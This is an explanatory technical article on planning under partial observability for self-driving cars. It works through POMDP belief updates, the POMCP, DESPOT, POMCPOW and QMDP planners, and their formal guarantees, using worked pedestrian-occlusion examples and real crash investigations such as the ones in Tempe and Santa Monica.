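# Planning for autonomous vehicles that cannot see everything: POMDP methods and their formal guarantees

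## What a self-driving car cannot know, and how a POMDP describes it

An autonomous vehicle, or self-driving car, is a road vehicle that a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Perception software uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses) to list objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and a planner chooses the car's own movement, usually several times a second. By January 2026 Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, was offering rides with no human monitor on board in half a dozen American cities, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

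A self-driving car never knows the full *state* of the road, which is everything about the car and its surroundings that matters for the next decision, including what the car cannot see. The standard mathematical model for choosing actions without full knowledge of the state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a decision-maker acts step by step and learns about the state only through uncertain observations.

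Engineers disagree about how to keep a car safe under such uncertainty. Some choose the action with the best average outcome, while others plan for the worst situation the car cannot rule out. Some use software to prove properties of the model, and others use recorded data to put limits on how wrong the sensors can be. Still others rely mainly on records of miles driven and crashes.

### Four gaps in the car's knowledge

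Perception software can misinterpret what the sensors detect. In the best-documented case, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the vehicle's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of how the software classified her.

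| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
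| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

Radar detected the pedestrian when the SUV was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked an object there until the collision. But the software kept changing the object's class and never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class, and it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. Each new label therefore turned a person walking towards the SUV's lane into a new object with no known movement. When the software finally determined that she was in the SUV's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, a design rule delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and the SUV struck her at 39 mph.

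The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes. The crash is poor evidence about the cars of 2026, but it clearly shows how a planner can go wrong when it works from one label at a time and discards the rest.

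A car can also get wrong information from a person. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant answered no, although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out, and the Waymo drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the incident based on the NTSB's preliminary findings.

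A second gap is *occlusion*, which happens when a vehicle, a building or the road itself blocks the sensors' view. Better labelling does not help with this. At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five vehicles stood in the opposite lane, queuing for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, moved to its front and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

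These facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The speed limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before it. Local police told reporters that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

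Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and cut the speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, in its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. This compares reactions and apparently takes the approach speed as given, but an attentive driver might have gone slower than 17 mph past a school at drop-off time, alongside a line of stopped cars. But Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, that many people do not, and that a faster car would have done much more harm. How much a lower speed would have helped depends on stopping distances and on how much delay is acceptable.

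The regulator is also interested in the approach. On 28 January 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), its purpose is to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour and the presence of children. PE26001 appears to be still open, as no closing notice or upgrade to a fuller investigation has come to light. The latest document to become public from its file is Waymo's reply to an information request, in which NHTSA asked, among other things, how the cars recognise school zones and groups of children. The public copy includes the questions but not the answers. The NTSB, which is running its own investigation, said on 3 March 2026 that all aspects of the crash remained under review and that it had not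 yet determined the probable cause.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three earlier Waymo collisions that followed the same pattern. In October 2023, a city bus hid a passenger car at an intersection in San Francisco. In February 2024, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, also at a San Francisco intersection. Two months later, in Phoenix, an SUV waiting in the next lane hid a car that was turning left across the Waymo's path. The injuries were minor and the collision reports assign no blame; the human drivers and riders involved had not avoided the crashes either. Apple, which was testing cars in California, reported 11 occasions in 2023 when the safety driver had to take over because of an obstructed view.

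Range limits a sensor even when nothing blocks its view, because it returns nothing useful beyond a certain distance or below a certain level of light. In Tempe, the forward camera's recording first shows the pedestrian about two seconds before the impact. A car at 44 mph travels about 39 metres in that time and needs about 28 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber's system allowed. A planner using only that camera would have had about 0.6 seconds to decide, and less in practice, because brakes take time to build up force. The limit depends on both the sensor and the scene. Radar had detected her more than three seconds before the camera did, and NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than it appears in the video.

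No sensor measures what people intend to do, so the last gap remains even when the view is perfect. Uber's software filled this gap with rules. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it predicted would stay still, and no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only after labelling the person a pedestrian continuously, which it never did in Tempe.

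A person hidden behind a van may step into view, but a car can only infer what that person intends from how they move. Sometimes the car can act to learn more. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers mean to do. It loses time at first but gets through sooner as a result. Other road users may not have a definite intention to discover, because, as Nyberg and colleagues note, they are sometimes uncertain about their own next move.

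### The model and its belief

The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965 for systems that move among a discrete set of states that the decision-maker cannot see directly. Operations researchers developed it and coined the abbreviation POMDP. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra brought the model into artificial intelligence with their 1998 article *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*.

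In the notation of Lauri and colleagues, a POMDP that runs for a fixed number of steps is a list of nine items, $\langle h, S, A, \Omega, T, O, R, \gamma, b_0 \rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of possible states. For a car, one state might fix the position, speed and goal of every road user nearby, whether in view or not.
- $A$ is the set of actions, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating.
- $\Omega$ is the set of observations, meaning every output that the sensors and the perception software can produce.
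- $T$ is the transition model. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the car takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- $O$ is the *observation model*. $P(o' \mid s', a)$ is the probability of output $o'$ if the car took action $a$ and the true state is now $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, a number that scores an action in a state. A designer might give a little for progress and take away a great deal for a collision.
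- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones.
- $h$ is the horizon, the number of steps.
- $b_0$ gives the probability of each state at the start.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into $T$, that the next state depends on the present state and action but not on earlier ones. If the car could see the state directly, the model would not need separate observations and would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process.

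Since it cannot, the car keeps a *belief* $b$, the probability distribution over states given everything it has done and observed so far. After each action $a$ and new observation $o'$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\eta(o' \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of the new state $s'$, averaged over every state the car might have been in and weighted by the old belief. The factor in front of the sum then corrects this prediction, raising the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowering the rest. Dividing by $\eta$, the overall probability of that observation under the old belief, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

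The belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that, within the model, it contains everything from the record of past actions and observations that is useful for the next decision. A *policy* can therefore be a rule that assigns an action to each belief, and the belief stays the same size as the record grows with every frame.

These nine items can describe all four gaps. For misreadings, the designer specifies in $O$ how often the perception software labels a pedestrian as a bicycle. In Tempe, such a table could have let the probability of "something crossing from the left" build up from frame to frame even as the labels changed. $O$ also describes occlusion and limited range, by giving the same output for states that differ only in whether somebody is there. An intention is a component of $s$ that shows only through its effect on how people move, which $T$ describes.

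### A pedestrian behind a parked van

As an example of the update, a car approaches a parked van that may have a pedestrian standing behind it. The two states are "present" and "absent", and the initial belief in "present" is 5%. The car's detector can sometimes make out part of a person, such as a head above the bonnet or feet under the chassis. It reports a pedestrian in 60% of frames if one is there and in 2% of frames if nobody is. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The pedestrian doesn't move between frames, so the forecast step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction step affects it.

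Suppose that the first frame is empty. The detector misses a pedestrian who is there 40% of the time, and correctly stays silent 98% of the time when nobody is:

$$b_1(\text{present}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.05}{0.40 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.020}{0.951} \approx 2.1\%$$

A second empty frame starts from this new belief:

$$b_2(\text{present}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.021}{0.40 \times 0.021 + 0.98 \times 0.979} = \frac{0.0084}{0.9678} \approx 0.9\%$$

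If the detector reports someone in the very first frame instead, the belief jumps:

$$b_1(\text{present}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.030}{0.049} \approx 61\%$$

Of 1,000 vans like this one, 50 have a pedestrian behind them, and the detector reports 30 of those. The other 950 have nobody behind them, but the detector still reports a pedestrian for 19. So 30 of the 49 reports are true, or about 61%, which is lower than people often expect from a detector that so rarely raises a false alarm. If the detector reports a pedestrian only in the third frame, after two frames with no report, the same calculation gives a 21% chance that someone is there.

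These calculations treat each frame as independent evidence, which is wrong if the detector's errors repeat from frame to frame. They also assume that nobody else arrives. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each frame that someone walks up behind the van unseen. The forecast step adds a little probability back every frame, so the second empty frame leaves 1.3% instead of 0.9%, and the belief never falls below about 0.7%, however many empty frames follow.

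If a solid wall stood in place of the van, the detector would give the same outputs at the same rates whether or not anyone was behind it. The correction would cancel out, and the belief would stay at 5% for as long as the car looked. The car in Santa Monica was in roughly this position until the girl came out from between the cars. Until then, the only grounds for slowing down were general ones, such as the school, the hour and the queue of vehicles with children getting out. In these terms, NHTSA's question about appropriate caution is largely about the initial belief and how heavily the reward weighs a collision against delay, whatever planning method the car uses.

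### What a guarantee consists of

Many methods for planning under this kind of uncertainty come with a *guarantee*, a proved statement that some property holds, always or with a given probability, if the stated assumptions are true. To judge a guarantee, a reader needs to know the property, how certain it is to hold, and the assumptions.

Let $B$ be the set of bad states, such as collisions, and $G$ the set of goal states. A *safety property* requires that the state never enters $B$, a *reachability property* that it eventually enters $G$, and a *reach-avoid property* that it enters $G$ without passing through $B$ first. A car that stops short of the van and waits there forever satisfies the safety property but is useless, so proving safety alone does little to show that a planner can drive. One recorded collision refutes a safety property, but no finite recording can refute a reachability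 property, because the car might still arrive later. In practice, the designer therefore sets a deadline.

A guarantee holds either always or with some probability, and a probability means little without a period of time. Suppose a planner keeps the chance of a collision below one in a million in each second, and the risk in each second is independent of the others. The chance of a collision can reach 0.36% over an hour of driving, and 73% over a year for a car that drives an hour a day.

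The planner of Nyberg and colleagues keeps track of every place where an unseen road user could be, and guarantees that the car always avoids collisions, even with those road users. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the software correctly detects and tracks every object in the car's line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. It would not have applied in Tempe, where the software mislabelled a woman in plain view. In Santa Monica, whether it applied would depend on whether the rules written into the model included the possibility of a child running out between stopped cars.

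The strength of the guarantee changes what the car may do at the van. An "always" guarantee depends only on the *belief support*, the set of states with a probability above zero. That set includes a hidden pedestrian whether her probability is 61% or 0.9%, so the car must drive as if she were there. If the guarantee is instead a 99% chance of passing this van without hitting anyone, the car can drive on at normal speed after two empty frames, because even if every hidden pedestrian stepped out in front of it, the chance of a collision would be at most 0.9%. After one empty frame that bound is 2.1%, so the car cannot continue at normal speed unless the designer adds an assumption about how rarely people step out. If the detector actually catches only 30% of hidden pedestrians instead of 60%, the correct belief after two empty frames is 2.6%, and the 99% guarantee fails at this van even though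 its proof is correct.

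## Choosing actions on a belief: how POMDP planners work

The most common rule for acting on a belief is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the best expected result. Kurniawati, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, argues that strategies of this kind automatically balance gathering information against reaching the goal, which could keep a robot reliable even near the limits of its abilities. The rule gives collisions no special status. Applied to a car, the idea is that a single scale of penalties is enough to cover both collisions and delay. If the penalty for a collision is large enough, the car will slow down when one is likely enough. If delay is also penalized, the car will take an extra second to look whenever the expected benefit of looking outweighs the penalty for that second.

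The rule takes the form of an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Let $V^*(b)$ be the value of the belief $b$, meaning the expected total reward for a car that starts from $b$ and always acts as well as possible:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a}\left[\sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \eta(o' \mid b,a)\,V^*(b')\right]$$

The first sum is the immediate reward of action $a$, averaged over the states the car might be in. The second sum covers the next step. For each observation $o'$ that might follow, it multiplies the probability $\eta$ of that observation by the value of the new belief $b'$ that Bayes' rule would produce. The quantity in the brackets is the action's *Q-value*, and the best action is the one that maximizes it.

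The second sum includes the value of information. An action with no immediate reward can still have the highest Q-value if the observations that follow it would make an uncertain belief more precise, because the car can then choose better actions.

### The verdict at the van

Suppose that a pedestrian behind the parked van, if there is one, steps out in front of the car with a probability of 20%. A collision costs 1,000. Slowing down costs 5 and removes the danger. Costs are negative rewards, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected cost. At the initial belief of 5%, driving on costs

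$$0.05 \times 0.20 \times 1000 = 10,$$

which is more than 5, so the car slows. After one empty frame the belief is 2.1%, driving on costs 4.2, and the car drives on. The verdict changes at a belief of 2.5%, where the two costs are equal.

It also changes with the penalties, even if the car's knowledge stays the same. With a penalty of 10,000 per collision, the threshold falls to 0.25%. If people can walk up behind the van unseen, at the rate of 1% per frame assumed earlier, the belief never drops below about 0.7%, so this car would slow at every such van however long it watched. If the penalty for slowing is 12 instead of 5, perhaps because a lorry is close behind, a car with a collision penalty of 1,000 drives on even at a belief of 5%.

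The figure of 1,000 reflects a designer's judgement, not a measurement, that one collision is as bad as 200 slowdowns. In *Tutorial on Sampling-based POMDP-planning for Automated Driving*, Bey, Tratz and colleagues set a penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash and 64 for each second of braking at 4 metres per second squared, so in their simulation a crash weighs as much as about 15,600 seconds of such braking.

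Suppose the car has a third action, which is to creep forward until it sees the whole space behind the van, at a speed from which it can always stop. Creeping costs 2. The car then knows whether someone is there, so it slows (cost 5) if so and drives on (cost 0) if not. At a 5% belief that someone is there, the expected cost is $2 + 0.05 \times 5 = 2.25$, less than half the cost of slowing straight away.

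| Belief that someone is there | Drive on | Slow | Creep forward | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 122 | 5 | 5.05 | slow |
| 5% | 10 | 5 | 2.25 | creep |
| 2.1% | 4.2 | 5 | 2.1 | creep |
| 0.9% | 1.8 | 5 | 2.05 | drive on |

Looking is worthwhile when the car's estimated probability of danger is between about 1% and 60%. Above that range, the car would almost certainly slow down anyway, and below it, the danger is too small to justify the delay.

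The value of another observation also depends on its accuracy. Suppose the car could take only one more frame from its ordinary detector, which catches 60% of hidden pedestrians. Starting from a 5% belief that a pedestrian is present, it would slow if the detector reported one and drive on otherwise, at an average cost of about 4.2, excluding the cost of the frame. That is only 0.8 lower than the cost of slowing without another frame, so a frame with a cost of 2 would not be worth taking.

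### Why no car solves the equation exactly

The cost of each plan at the van is a straight line when plotted against the belief $b$: $200b$ for driving on, 5 for slowing and $2 + 5b$ for creeping. The best plan at any belief is the one with the lowest line there, and it changes where the lowest lines cross. Every POMDP with a fixed number of steps has this structure, with flat surfaces in place of lines when there are more than two states. Exact methods work backwards from the last step and store one surface for each plan that might be best at some belief.

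The number of plans limits exact methods. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ observations, adding one step can turn a set of $n$ plans into $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$ plans. With three actions and two observations, as in the van example, there are up to 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Software can discard plans that are never best, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

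Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For problems with no fixed end, some basic questions cannot be answered by any algorithm. Kurniawati recalls that most test problems once had fewer than 30 states and that the best solvers still took many hours to solve them. The first breakthrough was a solver that computed good actions only for a sample of beliefs and could handle 870 states. A road scene with ten other road users, each in one of 100 places, has $10^{20}$ states.

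*Online* planners reduce the work further by looking for a good action only at the car's current belief. They build a tree whose branches alternate between actions the car could take and observations it could then receive. This tree still grows quickly, with $|A|^t|\Omega|^t$ nodes at depth $t$, or 60 million after ten steps in the van example. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) separates two causes of the difficulty. The "curse of dimensionality" is the growth in the number of states, and the "curse of history" is the growth in the number of action-observation sequences. Modern online planners reduce both by random sampling.

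### Particles and tree search in POMCP

A *particle* is one guess at the full state, such as "a pedestrian is standing behind the van". A planner can represent a belief as a large set of particles in which each state appears roughly in proportion to its probability. If the probability of a pedestrian behind the van is 5%, about 50 of 1,000 particles include one.

To update the set, the planner draws a particle, simulates it for one step and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. After an empty frame, it keeps on average 20 of the 50 particles with a pedestrian and 931 of the 950 without. This puts the probability of a pedestrian at 20/951, or 2.1%, which matches the result from Bayes' rule.

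Small sets of particles can omit rare possibilities. When the belief that a pedestrian is behind the van is 0.9%, a random set of 100 particles has a 40% chance of including no pedestrian. The planner then treats that space as certainly empty, and later detector reports cannot correct it unless the model lets people arrive or the planner adds new particles.

Partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP) uses particles for the belief and for the search. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced it in 2010. Each node of its tree stands for a history $h$ of actions and observations and stores a visit count $N(h)$ and an average result $V(h)$. The planner repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

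1. It draws a particle from the current belief and treats it as the true state.
2. It moves down the tree. At each node it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of $V(ha) + c\sqrt{\log N(h)/N(ha)}$, where $ha$ is the history extended by $a$. The simulator then produces the next state and an observation, which determine the next node.
3. When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds a node for it and plays on with a simple rule, such as random actions.
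4. It adds up the rewards and updates the counts and averages of all the nodes it passed.

The square root in the second step is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its size. When time runs out, the planner takes the action with the highest average. It then follows the branch that matches the real observation. The node on that branch becomes the root of the next search, its particles become the new belief, and the planner deletes the rest of the tree.

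POMCP needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. Silver and Veness used it to play a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only nearby parts of the maze. The game has about $10^{56}$ states, and POMCP played it well with at most a few seconds of computing per move.

The constant $c$ needs careful tuning when crashes are rare and heavily penalized. Bey and colleagues simulated a car approaching a possible obstacle in fog at 30 metres per second, using an algorithm related to POMCP with 5,000 simulations per decision. With $c = 1$, the search in some runs explored too little to find the branches that ended in a crash, and the car failed to stop. With $c = 1000$, the car slowed until it could determine whether the obstacle was there, then stopped or sped up again.

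They also found that ordinary averaging caused an error in the other direction, making the car brake much too early. The average included simulations in which the car crashed only because the search was trying out a bad action, so driving on looked worse than it was. They corrected this by assuming the car would take the best known action at each later step.

### Sampled scenarios in DESPOT

Ye and colleagues built their planner, the determinized sparse partially observable tree (DESPOT), around a fixed set of *scenarios*. A scenario is a starting state drawn from the belief plus a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. At the van, one scenario might contain a pedestrian who will step out in the second frame if the car is still moving. The planner tests every course of action against the same scenarios, so it compares them under the same random draws.

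The tree then branches only on observations that occur in some scenario. With $K$ scenarios and a depth of $D$ steps, it has on the order of $|A|^D K$ nodes, however many observations the sensors could produce. DESPOT builds only part of this tree. It keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the value at each node, extends the tree where the gap between them matters most, and stops when the gap at the root is small enough or time runs out.

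A policy that does well on 500 scenarios may do so only because it fits the quirks of those scenarios. DESPOT therefore maximises $\hat V_\pi - \lambda|\pi|$, the average result of a policy $\pi$ minus a penalty proportional to its size $|\pi|$, the number of decision points it contains.

The penalty cannot help if the sample contains too few collisions. At a belief of 5%, driving past the van causes a collision in 1% of cases, so 500 scenarios contain five collisions on average. About 12% of such samples contain two or fewer. In those samples, the estimated average cost of driving on is 4 or less, and a planner choosing only between driving on and slowing wrongly chooses to drive on. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) mentions later work that draws scenarios from a different distribution. This method can sample dangerous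 cases more often than the belief would and then give each of them less weight.

### Continuous observations, POMCPOW and the QMDP shortcut

A lidar measures distances such as 14.3718 metres, so a simulator of its readings will practically never produce the same one twice. In POMCP, every simulation therefore adds a new branch, and the tree never gets deeper than one step.

A partial remedy is to cap the number of branches at each node and reuse old ones, which makes the tree deeper. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, proved that even with this remedy, the search plans as though the car will know everything after its next action, however long the search runs. This happens because each branch holds only the single simulated state that produced its observation. If that state includes a pedestrian, the rest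 of the branch assumes that she is certainly there.

POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening) puts many states into each branch and weights each one by the probability of the observation in that state. A branch for a faint lidar return can then contain states with and without a pedestrian, in sensible proportions. In addition to a simulator, the designer must supply a formula for the probability of each observation in each state, which is hard to write accurately for a car's perception software.

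Planning as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step has a name, QMDP, and some designers use it deliberately. It first solves the much easier problem in which the car always sees the true state, which gives a Q-value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each state and action. It then averages these values over the belief:

$$a_{\text{QMDP}} = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

QMDP needs little computation and accounts for uncertainty about the current state. But it places no value on gathering information, because its formula assumes the true state will be known from the next step onwards.

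Suppose that the van blocks the detector completely until the car creeps forward, and that the car has a fourth action, hanging back for a second, which costs 1 and reveals nothing. At a belief of 5%, the true cost of hanging back is $1 + 2.25 = 3.25$, since the car faces the same choice a second later. Creeping straight away costs only 2.25. QMDP, however, scores hanging back at $1 + 0.05 \times 5 = 1.25$, as though the car will be able to see past the van a second later, so the car hangs back. Because it learns nothing by doing so, it makes the same choice every second and hangs back indefinitely.

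Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured the effect in a test problem called Light Dark. A robot on a line must stop exactly at a target, but can locate itself well only in a lit region some distance away. Stopping at the target earns 100 points, stopping anywhere else loses 100, and each step loses 1. The best strategy is to go to the light first. Over 1,000 simulations, POMCPOW averaged 56 points. QMDP averaged −6 and DESPOT −7, because they sent the robot straight to the target without first finding out where it was.

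The advantage can disappear when the car doesn't have to act specifically to gather information. In a simulated lane-changing task in the same paper, the car learned enough about other drivers just by driving, and DESPOT outperformed POMCPOW.

### What the theorems bound

Silver and Veness proved that the values in POMCP's tree converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations goes to infinity, provided that the belief is correct and $c$ is suitable. The average error shrinks in proportion to $\log N/N$, where $N$ is the number of visits to a node. The theorem does not bound the error after a fixed planning time, such as a tenth of a second. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the running time can grow as a tower of exponentials, because the search can keep returning to a branch that looks good and leave a better one almost unexplored.

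DESPOT has a bound for a finite sample. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the theorem's version of the penalised score, and $\pi$ any policy to compare it with. With a probability of at least $1-\tau$,

$$V_{\hat\pi} \ge \rho\left(V_\pi - W\gamma^D - W\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}\ln\frac{2}{\tau}}\right) - \frac{W}{\alpha(1+\alpha)K}\left(|\pi|\ln(KD|A||\Omega|) + \ln\frac{8}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $V_{\hat\pi}$ and $V_\pi$ are the two policies' expected total rewards from the current belief. $W = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest total reward any plan could earn, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step after shifting all rewards so that none is negative. The number $\alpha$ can be any value between 0 and 1, and $\rho = (1-\alpha)/(1+\alpha)$. The loss shrinks as the number of scenarios $K$ grows, and it is smaller if some simple policy, with a small $|\pi|$, is already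 close to optimal. It depends on the numbers of actions and observations only through their logarithms.

Realistic numbers make the bound very loose. Suppose $R_{\max}$ is the van's collision penalty of 1,000, the discount factor is 0.95, the confidence is 95% and the planner uses 500 scenarios, which Ye and colleagues found can work well for some large problems. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the square-root term alone allows a loss of about 2,400, more than the penalty for two collisions. Reducing that term to 5, the penalty for slowing, would take about 118 million scenarios. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks the term but guarantees a smaller share of the comparison policy's value.

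Lim and colleagues proved an error bound for planners that represent beliefs by weighted particles. They replace the original problem with one whose states are sets of $C$ particles, and show that if $C$ is large enough, the optimal Q-values of the two problems differ by no more than a chosen amount with high probability. Any good planner for fully observable problems can then solve the particle problem, and its own error adds to the error from the particles.

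The required $C$ does not depend directly on the number of states or observations, but it grows steeply with the number of steps ahead. It also grows if some observation is far more probable in the true state than on average. At the van, the detector reports a pedestrian with probability 60% if someone is there and 4.9% overall, a ratio of 12. This ratio rises as hidden pedestrians become rarer.

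With the van's rewards and penalties, ten planning steps and an accuracy of 5, the theorem's formula gives about 500 trillion particles. A modest number was enough in the paper's experiments, so the theorem supports the approach in principle more than it shows that a particular car has chosen a good action.

*Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Barenboim and Indelman, 2023) derives bounds that hold with certainty whenever the search stops. The method adds up the exact probabilities of the futures that the search has examined and assumes the best and the worst about the rest. In the simplest case, if $\bar V$ is the contribution of the examined futures and $u$ is the probability of all the others, the true value of a policy lies between $\bar V + u V_{\min}$ and $\bar V + u V_{\max}$, where $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible total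 rewards. The planner can permanently discard an action if its best case is worse than another action's worst case.

In the van example, ruling out driving on takes far less search than proving it right. At a belief of 5%, the planner can reject driving on once it has found collisions with a combined probability above 0.5%, half the total collision probability, because their expected cost already exceeds that of slowing. At a belief of 2.1%, driving on has the lower expected cost, but only by 0.8. Any unexamined future might be a collision with a cost of 1,000, so the planner must examine futures covering all but 0.08% of the probability before it can be sure.

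An extended version from April 2025 lets the planner skip states as well as observations and proves that one way of searching reaches the optimal value in finite time. The method works only for problems with discrete states and observations, and it needs explicit probabilities for both. On a small problem about listening at two doors before opening one, a version of POMCP that used these bounds to guide its search averaged 1.5 points against −5.6 for the original, but on a navigation problem it scored 61 against 68. Barenboim and Indelman allowed some searches for a provably optimal action up to an hour, which is too long for a car, but a search stopped early still gives valid, though wider, bounds.

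All these results limit how much expected reward a planner loses compared with the best possible policy, but not the probability of a collision. Without the option of creeping, the optimal action at a belief of 2.1% is to drive on, which has a 0.42% chance of hitting a pedestrian. A planner proven optimal would therefore cause about four collisions per 1,000 such vans. A planner within 1 unit of optimal might lose that unit through a little extra delay or an extra 0.1% chance of a collision, and the guarantee is the same either way.

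When every reward is a cost, a plan's expected cost puts a ceiling on its collision probability. If each collision costs 1,000, a plan with an expected cost of at most 5.2 has at most a 0.52% chance of causing one. But this ceiling depends on the cost assigned to a collision, and it becomes looser as the plan's other costs grow. Designers who want to choose the ceiling have to add it as a separate constraint.

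The comparison with the best possible policy is also made entirely within the model. With the weaker detector described earlier, the correct belief after two empty frames is 2.6% instead of 0.9%, so driving on has an expected cost of 5.2, more than slowing. A planner that uses the wrong detection rate computes a cost of 1.8 and drives on.

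## POMDP planners in driving tasks, and their results

The van model has only two states, but real traffic has many more unknowns. A designer must decide which of them go into the state, which actions the car can choose from and how to score the outcomes. These decisions limit every planner, because search cannot find a danger that the model leaves out.

### A golf cart among pedestrians

Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, put a POMDP planner on a robot golf cart and drove it among pedestrians on a university plaza in Singapore. The state contains the cart's position, heading and speed, and each pedestrian's position, speed and goal. A goal is a place a person is walking to, except for one goal that means standing still. In the model, people walk straight towards their goals, with small random deviations.

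The pedestrians' goals are the main hidden variable. The planner treats the measured positions as exact because Bai and colleagues judged the sensor noise too small to affect decisions much. The cart has three actions: accelerate, hold speed and decelerate. A separate program chooses the path and steers, which keeps the search tree small. The reward function includes a very large penalty if a pedestrian comes within a set distance of the cart, a large reward for arriving, a penalty for driving below top speed and a small penalty for each change of speed.

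Bai and colleagues use a pedestrian on a pavement to explain why the cart needs to plan ahead. Suppose there is a 51% chance that he stays and a 49% chance that he crosses. A planner that acts on the most likely case accelerates to pass him. He then starts to turn, the probability of crossing rises to 65%, and the cart brakes but is going too fast to stop in time. A POMDP planner considers that possible turn when it chooses its first action.

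*Intention-Aware Motion Planning*, an earlier paper by Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, also assumed a limited set of hidden intentions. According to Bai and colleagues, its planner computed a policy in advance for a fixed environment, chose an action for each pedestrian separately and then took the most cautious of those actions. The golf cart instead used DESPOT, which considered all the pedestrians together and replanned three times a second.

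The cart drove safely and smoothly, but a golf cart is slow and needs little room to stop, so the test is weak evidence of how the planner would perform in a car at 30 mph. *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018), a later system from some of the same researchers, added a model of how pedestrians avoid the vehicle and one another, and ran on a robot scooter in a dense crowd.

### Hidden traits and hidden places

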